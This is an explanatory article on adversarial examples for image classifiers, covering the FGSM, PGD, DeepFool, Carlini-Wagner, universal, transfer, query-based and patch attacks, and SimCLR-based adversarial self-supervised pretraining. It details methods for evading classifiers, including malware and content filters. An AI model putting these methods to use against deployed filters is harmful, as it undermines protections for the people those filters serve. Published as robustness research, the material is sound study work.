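# Adversarial examples in image classification and adversarial augmentation in self-supervised learning

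## What are adversarial examples, and what is self-supervised learning?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known examples are photographs. For instance, a network may label a photograph correctly but label a nearly identical copy as an ostrich. Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without human labels. The network learns by solving a task whose answers come from the data themselves, and what it learns can then be used for other tasks. The two subjects are connected because the method for making adversarial examples also works on a network trained without labels, and the altered images can be used to train that network further.

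### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. An image classifier is a function that turns such a list, $x$, into one probability per class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. A loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an image whose true class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. This loss is zero when $p_y$ is 1 and about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

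Training uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training procedure moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the pixels, so the same calculation with the weights held fixed gives $\nabla_x L$, a list of 3,072 rates, one per pixel value. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that value would raise the loss. An attacker can therefore use $\nabla_x L$ to find which pixel values to change, and in which direction, to push the network toward an error. For a linear classifier, whose score is $w \cdot x + b$, the gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is the weight vector $w$, which is the same for every image.

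### How researchers found them

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* took a correctly classified image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution. They used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the wrong label $l$, and adjusted the weighting until the network returned $l$.

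The attack worked on every image tested, in every network studied. AlexNet, a deep network for ImageNet photographs, classified a random selection of images as ostriches after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is under two of the 255 brightness steps. A comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

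The direction is also partly shared between different networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled up the same perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1 in size, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary of the network it was made for, so it often falls short of another network's boundary.

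Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed this out after people had taken the vulnerability to be a flaw of deep learning. Security researchers had known about it for longer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen changes of wording got a message past a linear classifier while keeping it readable.

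The closest forerunner is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues published in 2013 (the copy online dates from 2017). Their classifiers gave each item a score $g(x)$, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate", and the attack followed the gradient of $g$ downhill while staying within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the starting item $x^0$:

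$$x^* = \arg\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max} .$$

The researchers altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that it was classified as a 7, and then turned to PDF files that carry malware, where the features are keyword counts and the attacker can only add keywords. A linear support vector machine, a type of classifier older than deep learning, almost always failed after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Small neural networks seemed much more robust, but this was because the attack was weak. The networks' score was so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, the networks failed too.

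According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what a network had learned, and expected that changing its classification would require a visible change to the object or the background. They therefore fixed the error and looked for the smallest change that would cause it. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. Biggio and Roli think a fixed limit is the better test of security, since an attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. Most research on robust training also uses a fixed limit.

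### Budgets, goals and access

That limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the altered image is $x + \delta$. The size of $\delta$ is usually measured with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, so a budget in this norm lets every pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$. On small colour images the common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets each value go up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

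The two norms allow different perturbations. On a 32-by-32 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that researchers often use on such images. Yet that L2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity limit does not. A network robust under one norm may therefore fail under the other, so a robustness figure means little without the norm and $\epsilon$.

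An untargeted attack succeeds with any error: it looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, and lowers the loss for that answer instead. In the example of Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the targeted attacker must get a cat labelled a dog, while the untargeted one is content with anything other than a cat. (Biggio and Roli say "error-specific" and "error-generic", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular victims.)

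Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can still train a substitute model and attack that, relying on the examples that fool it to fool the target too. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled with the target classifier's outputs, and evaded the target nearly as often as with full knowledge. Researchers mostly measure robustness under white-box attack because they think a defence should withstand the worst case.

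### Why a small norm is only a stand-in

The budget is meant to keep the correct label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows, so every image within a small enough radius of $x$ should keep the label of $x$, and nobody has to check the altered images. But a norm does not depend on where in the picture the changes fall. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the examples of a slight rotation, which is almost invisible to a person but produces a large pixel distance, and the removal of a few important edges, which can change what people see even when the distance is small. In the words of *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in a norm may be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two images to look alike.

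In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that p-norms match human perception. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks. Two of the perturbations to the cat photograph each changed 288 red values by the same amount, one at randomly scattered pixels and the other around the eyes. At equal strength, these two perturbations have the same size in every p-norm, including L2 and L-infinity, so if any p-norm matched perception, people would have noticed both at the same strength. The median strength at which participants noticed the change was 62 brightness steps for the scattered pixels and 37 for the eyes.

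Three photographs are a small sample, and the participants could compare each copy with its original, which viewers in real life often cannot do. Still, one clear mismatch is enough to refute a claim about all images. The same researchers surveyed 27 highly cited papers that used these norms and found that half used them because other papers had.

The idea that "a person sees no difference" is imprecise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that such perturbations also affect people's perception. Gilmer and colleagues note that by 2018 the perturbations in the literature were usually large enough to see, and that many real attackers would not care whether people noticed the changes. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match past an automatic filter can crop the picture as visibly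 as viewers will tolerate. The norm budget is best taken as a convention that makes results comparable and gives the attack a precise mathematical form. A network that withstands the attack has only been shown to resist changes within that budget.

### Pretraining without labels: SimCLR

Everything so far has needed the true label $y$, at least to determine what counts as an error. Labels are expensive, and self-supervised pretraining doesn't need them. Most work on adversarial pretraining builds on SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

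Take a batch of $N$ images. Make two random copies, or views, of each: crop a random part and resize it, perhaps flip it, distort the colours, blur it. That gives $2N$ views. An encoder $f$, usually a standard image network called a ResNet, turns each view into a vector $h$, its representation. A small extra network $g$, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. Any two views of different images form a negative pair, so each positive pair comes with $2(N-1)$ negatives for free. Training then adjusts $f$ and $g$ so that the $z$ vectors of positive pairs point the same way and those of negative pairs do not. For views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

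$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)} .$$

In this formula:

- $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the projected vectors of the two views, and $z_k$ is that of any view in the batch.
- $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
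- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive constant; the smaller it is, the more a small difference in similarity counts.
- $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum leaves out the comparison of a view with itself.

The total loss is the average over all positive pairs, in both directions. Chen and colleagues call it NT-Xent, but it is more commonly called InfoNCE. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes SimCLR's loss in the InfoNCE form.

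The formula is the cross-entropy loss for identifying which of the other $2N-1$ views comes from the same image as view $i$. If all the similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log(2N-1)$, the value for guessing uniformly at random. The loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels, which makes an attack without labels possible.

After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder, since $h$ works better than $z$ for later tasks. The choice of views matters as much as the loss. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about their content. SimCLR distorts the colours to prevent this. Stronger colour distortion combined with blur raised the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on SimCLR's representations from 59.6% to 64.5%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with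 labels from 77.0% to 75.4%. Contrastive training seems to benefit from a harder task than supervised training does. Adversarial perturbations can make the matching task even harder.

### Testing a pretrained encoder

Four collections of labelled photographs recur in the experiments.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, in 100 classes.
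- STL-10 has ten classes at 96 by 96 pixels, with only 5,000 labelled training images but 100,000 unlabelled ones.
- ImageNet, in its usual version of 2012, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

An encoder doesn't predict classes, so researchers add a classifier to test it. In linear evaluation, they freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on its representations using ordinary labelled images, and measure accuracy on test images. A linear layer can do little by itself, so high accuracy is evidence of good representations. With more training and larger networks, SimCLR reached 76.5% on ImageNet under linear evaluation, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Researchers can also test the same frozen encoder and linear layer on adversarial images to measure robust accuracy.

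A variant keeps the encoder frozen but trains the linear layer on adversarial examples. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), who proposed it in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call it robust linear evaluation. With $\psi$ for the weights of the linear layer, the only ones that change, it solves

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\psi, x+\delta, y) \Big] ,$$

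where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled training images. The choice of test makes a real difference. One and the same encoder from Kim and colleagues, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with perturbed views, had a robust accuracy of 40.3% with an ordinary linear layer and 47.7% with an adversarially trained one, both at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images went the other way, from 83.7% to 80.4%. Comparing one method's figure under the ordinary test with another's under the robust test would be a serious mistake.

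Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained encoder and updates the whole network on labeled data through adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the current loss. This is usually closest to how someone with labels who wants a robust classifier would use the encoder. It is also the least direct test of pretraining, because the fine-tuning would produce some robustness from any starting point. Pretraining's contribution is the gain over the same adversarial training from random weights.

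The right test depends on why a model was trained on perturbed images, since success at one aim is not evidence of success at another. Some researchers want robustness. They report accuracy under a named attack and perturbation budget, along with accuracy on unaltered images to show how much was lost. Others want better representations for ordinary images. They treat perturbation as another kind of augmentation, like cropping, and report accuracy on unaltered images, often without testing against any attack.

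Researchers have tried to improve accuracy with adversarial examples since the term was coined. Szegedy and colleagues mixed them into the training of a small MNIST network and brought its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Dropout, another standard technique, reached about 1.3%, so adversarial training improved on it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. That improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images.

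## How are adversarial perturbations made?

Nearly every attack starts from the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, whether it keeps the perturbation within a fixed size limit or looks for the smallest change that causes an error. With either approach, a successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one because it produces an altered image that anyone can check. A failure shows only that this search found nothing with the settings used.

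### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues could not use the condition $f(x+r) = l$ directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Their weighted sum has the loss for the wrong label $l$ in its place:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + L(\theta, x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. A high $c$ keeps $r$ small but may leave the label unchanged, while a low $c$ changes the label with a larger $r$ than necessary. The attacker therefore tries several values and keeps the smallest $r$ that works. The minimiser is L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. This procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, because the search could not get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The loss of a deep network is not convex,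 so the result is an approximation, and a failure may just mean that the search got stuck.

The attack needs access to the whole model and is slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the attack at more than 50 seconds per image for a CIFAR-10 network on a laptop.

### The fast gradient sign method

On the same laptop and network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) took 0.18 seconds. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and needs only one gradient:

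$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

The formula comes from approximating the loss as linear near $x$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can be anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so each term is largest when $\delta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, regardless of the magnitude of $g_i$. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

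A linear score shows how much these small changes add up to. Suppose a classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the 3,072 values of a small colour image and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. To lower the score, FGSM moves each value by 0.031 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by only 0.00031, but all 3,072 moves push the same way:

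$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

An image with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46 and is no longer a cat. Now give each value a change of the same size but a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017 .$$

The FGSM shift is 55 times larger than the typical shift from random noise, although both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount. A random shift that large would be 55 standard deviations from the mean.

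For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the L-infinity budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, FGSM raised the error of such a classifier, trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was large, a quarter of the brightness range, but a person can still read the digits. At the same budget, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

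Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran FGSM on ImageNet with randomly chosen target labels and tried every step length. It produced the target label for 2% of images. An iterative version, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, did so for 99%. A network that withstands FGSM may therefore have no robustness.

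### DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest way to the boundary is a straight line at right angles to it:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

For the cat with a score of 0.5, this changes every pixel value by about 0.016, or a little over four brightness steps, and the L2 length of the change is 0.90. The full budget of eight steps is almost twice what the attacker needs.

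For a deep network, the attack computes the gradient of the score, treats the network as linear at that point, takes the step above, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary rather than beyond it, so the attacker finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2%. With more than two classes there are several boundaries to choose from. If the network currently answers $\hat{k}$, each rival class $k$ has an estimated distance of

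$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_{\hat{k}}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x)\|_2} ,$$

and each step goes towards the class for which this is smallest. The attack is therefore untargeted, and it needs the gradients of all the class scores it compares.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the L2 length of each perturbation relative to that of the image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 2.3% with DeepFool, 2.4% with L-BFGS and 12% with FGSM. The comparison with FGSM is somewhat unfair, because FGSM is not designed to keep L2 length small and had to use one value of $\epsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative. DeepFool found perturbations of about the same size in 1.1 seconds per image, a small fraction of the time L-BFGS took.

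DeepFool chooses each step greedily, so it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example. The distance it returns is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the formulation of Szegedy and colleagues and changed its parts. Their main change was to the loss. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities. If the network is nearly certain, these hardly respond to a small change in the pixels. For a loss of this kind, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the clean image and one half at the closest adversarial example, so no fixed $c$ can balance loss against distortion along the whole path. They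 used the logits instead. For a target label $t$, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t ,\; -\kappa\Big) .$$

The inner difference is positive when some other class scores higher than $t$. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term drops to zero once $t$ scores at least as high as every other class, and then only the size of the perturbation matters. A positive $\kappa$ makes the search continue until $t$ leads by at least $\kappa$.

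To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack sets $x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and optimises over $w$, which can take any value. It runs up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value of $c$, and tries 20 values in a binary search for the smallest one that works. It then rounds each pixel to the nearest brightness level an image file can store. Rounding can undo such a small perturbation. If it does, the attack changes individual pixel values until the classifier outputs the target label again.

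Carlini and Wagner's attack has versions for three measures of perturbation size, and all three produced the chosen label for every image they tried from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version needed perturbations averaging 0.006 in size to reach a random target label, or about one and a half brightness steps.

The attack was designed to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first one, and divides the logits by a large constant during training. The division is dropped at test time, so the logits are about 100 times larger than usual. Softmax then gives one class a probability of practically 1, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the gradient rounds to zero. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because they rely on this gradient, but the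 new attack still succeeded on every image.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also got an older attack to work by scaling the logits back down and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images. So distillation had left the adversarial examples in place and hidden the gradient that leads to them, a problem known as gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, distillation did raise the average L2 length of a successful perturbation from 0.33 to 0.60, but Carlini and Wagner count this as almost no added value.

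The attack still assumes full access to the model and logits that give useful gradients. It is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks, although no image took more than a few minutes. If it fails against a model, that is stronger evidence of robustness than a failure of FGSM, but it does not prove that the model is robust.

### Projected gradient descent

Most work on robust training uses an attack with a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard choice. It extends the iterative version of FGSM, and for the L-infinity norm it works as follows:

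1. Start at a random point within the budget: add to each pixel value of $x$ a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the budget. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, set it to exactly $\epsilon$ away, and clip anything outside the valid brightness range.
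4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If time allows, start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection, this is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big) .$$

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss, by descending on the loss's negative. On the linear score above, it does no better than FGSM, because the gradient is the same everywhere and both attacks move each pixel value to the same limit. It helps when the gradient changes direction along the way. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist PGD, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The network was the same in every test,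 so the ten-point drop from FGSM to 20-step PGD came entirely from a more thorough search. Restarts can matter too. On a robust MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps with one start to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 starts.

To see how much more a longer search could find, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended far apart and in nearly unrelated directions, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find anything much worse than PGD does. They also trained a network against PGD and found that it resisted the other attacks they tried. Minimising the Carlini and Wagner loss with 30 steps of PGD left the CIFAR-10 network at 46.8% accuracy, about the same as 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

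Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. The conjecture also doesn't help when the gradient is useless. On a distilled network whose gradient has rounded to zero, PGD with the cross-entropy loss would not move from its starting point, so the network would look perfectly robust. Partly for this reason, researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks.

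The same steps also work with a contrastive loss in place of $L$.

### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looked for a single $v$ that changes the label of most images it is added to. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images. If an image with $v$ added keeps its original label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would move it over a boundary. The algorithm adds that change to $v$ and projects $v$ back into the budget. It keeps going through the set until $v$ fools the desired share of images.

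The researchers used this method to build a perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 brightness steps. On 50,000 new images, the perturbations changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the label of more than 30% of new images. These figures count every changed label, including those on images the network had already misclassified.

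The attacker needs full access to a model to compute the universal perturbation $v$, but afterwards only has to add $v$ to an image. If the attack fails, that is little evidence that the model is robust, because the best perturbation made for a particular image is at least as effective on that image as any universal perturbation within the same size limit. A network that resists every universal perturbation could still be fooled on every image by perturbations made for each one separately.

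A universal perturbation made for one network also fools other networks to some extent. The one made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. For the one made for GoogLeNet, the range was 39.2% to 46.2%.

### Transfer to a model the attacker cannot see

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks under equal conditions, because earlier papers had often used weak baselines. Each attack was made on a substitute model, or surrogate. They altered 1,000 ImageNet-type images with a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, 10 steps. The surrogate was ResNet-50. Like VGG-16 and Inception-v3, it is a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches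 and compute how the patches relate to each other. The numbers are the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified.

| Attack, made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative, with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Iterative, with momentum and averaging | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
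| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Iterative FGSM fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, but it fools every other model in the table less often than plain FGSM does. Its many small steps seem to fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50. The improved attacks smooth the search. Momentum adds a share of the earlier gradients to the current one, so the direction changes less from step to step. Averaging replaces the gradient at one point with the mean gradient over nearby points. GRA, a more elaborate gradient-based attack, scored two points lower than iterative FGSM on the surrogate but fooled ViT six times as often.

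A low transfer rate may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a robust target. Testing ViT with iterative FGSM alone, for example, would have put its error at 7.5%. The benchmark is also limited because its perturbation budget is twice the usual 8/255 and its transformers are designs from 2020 and 2021 rather than recent large models. Its success rates on defended models may also overstate the effect of the attacks. An adversarially trained network misclassified 39.7% of images under iterative FGSM and 49.7% under GRA, a narrow range for two attacks of such different strength, so it probably misclassifies many of these images without any attack.

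The choice of surrogate also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and finds that examples made on adversarially trained models transfer much better than those made on ordinary ones. In the earlier *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, examples made on an ordinary MNIST network caused 19.6% errors in an adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors in the ordinary one. That comparison changes both the surrogate and the target, and the ordinary network is easier to fool. Mądry and colleagues kept the target the same, a robust CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 86.0% on PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples from a second robust copy, and 45.8% under direct attack. Resistance to transferred examples is thus weak evidence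 of robustness, especially when the surrogate is an ordinary network.

Transfer rates are averages, so an attacker can't use them to tell whether a particular example will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici (2021) showed it is nearly impossible to predict this reliably for an unseen model. This matters to an attacker who can only try once, or who loses something with each failed attempt.

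### Using only the model's answers

An attacker who can submit images to the target model can use its outputs instead of the gradient. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the numbers the model gives for each class, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient from queries. The attacker submits the image twice, once with one pixel value raised slightly and once with it lowered, and divides the difference in loss by the difference in pixel value. This gives one entry of the gradient. The gradient for a small colour image has 3,072 entries, so estimating all of it takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take almost 123,000. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once, in random directions or in blocks, but the estimate is rougher.

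If an attacker can see only the model's predicted labels, most small changes to the original image leave the label unchanged and so give the attacker no information. A decision-based attack can instead start with an image that the model already labels differently. It moves this image towards the original until the label is about to change back, then tries small random steps near the decision boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the label stays wrong.

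Attackers can also spend their queries on labels for training a surrogate, as Biggio and colleagues did with the PDF malware filters.

Attacks that use only the classifier's scores or labels do not need its gradient, so a defence that only hides the gradient does not stop them. They may still fail because they make too few queries or because the classifier's outputs are noisy. Limiting queries makes an attack harder without making the classifier more robust.

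### Physical objects and patches

So far the attacker has set every pixel directly. Someone who prints a sticker or paints an object controls only what stands in front of the camera. Distance, angle, lighting and the camera itself then alter the perturbation, and a very fine pattern may not survive. The usual remedy is to optimise for many conditions at once:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[ L(\theta, T(x, \delta), y) \big] ,$$

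where $T$ is a randomly drawn way of placing the altered object in a scene and photographing it. At each step the attacker draws several versions of $T$, averages the gradients and moves $\delta$ accordingly. The attack assumes that $T$ resembles the conditions the object will actually meet.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner cited experiments in which adversarial examples still worked after being photographed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used universal perturbations to fool a classifier on mobile phone photos, but they added the perturbation to the digital photo after taking it.

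A patch limits the area of the change instead of its strength. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $p$, the altered image is $(1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker may use any colours inside the patch, so the patch is usually easy to see. One of Carlini and Wagner's three attacks also limits the area, by minimising the number of changed pixels. It runs their L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes that pixel at its original value, and repeats with the remaining pixels. On ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels, changing 48 pixels (about 0.05% of the image) was enough on average to produce some wrong label, and changing 410 (about 0.5%) was enough to produce a randomly chosen one.

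These pixels could be anywhere in the image, and the attack chose them for that image alone, with full access to the network. A printed patch has to be a single connected area and keep working as the camera moves, so it generally needs to be larger. A patch that fails in a trial may have been too small, badly printed or optimised for the wrong viewing conditions, so a better patch might still work.

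## Why do image classifiers have adversarial examples?

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes fool classifiers. Some blame the network and others the training data, and several of their explanations could be true at once. Depending on the explanation, the remedy might be a less linear network, more training images, different training images, or a network with more room to represent what it has learned.

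### Many pixels and a nearly linear network

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to linearity. In a linear classifier, thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output, as they did for the cat score in the last section, and deep networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly. On this account, a large number of inputs and a locally linear response are enough to produce adversarial examples. A single gradient step should then be enough for an attack. Adversarial examples should also transfer between networks trained for the same task, because these networks learn similar weights.

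The evidence that local linearity explains adversarial examples is mixed. FGSM fools ordinary networks, but in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet test, its single step almost never produced the label the attacker chose, while many small steps nearly always did. The gradient must therefore change considerably over the distance an attack covers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

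A large number of pixels also isn't enough to make a classifier vulnerable, even a linear one. FGSM shifted the cat score by 0.96. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a typical cat photograph lies 0.1 from the midpoint between the classes, on the side that raises the cat score. The score is then 3072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3.1, and the attack fails. If each value lies only 0.01 from the midpoint, the score is 0.31 and the attack succeeds. Adding more pixels of the same kind increases the score and the attacker's shift by the same factor. The attack succeeds when the classifier relies on a signal that is weaker, pixel by pixel, than the attacker's budget. Linearity doesn't explain why a trained network would rely on such a signal.

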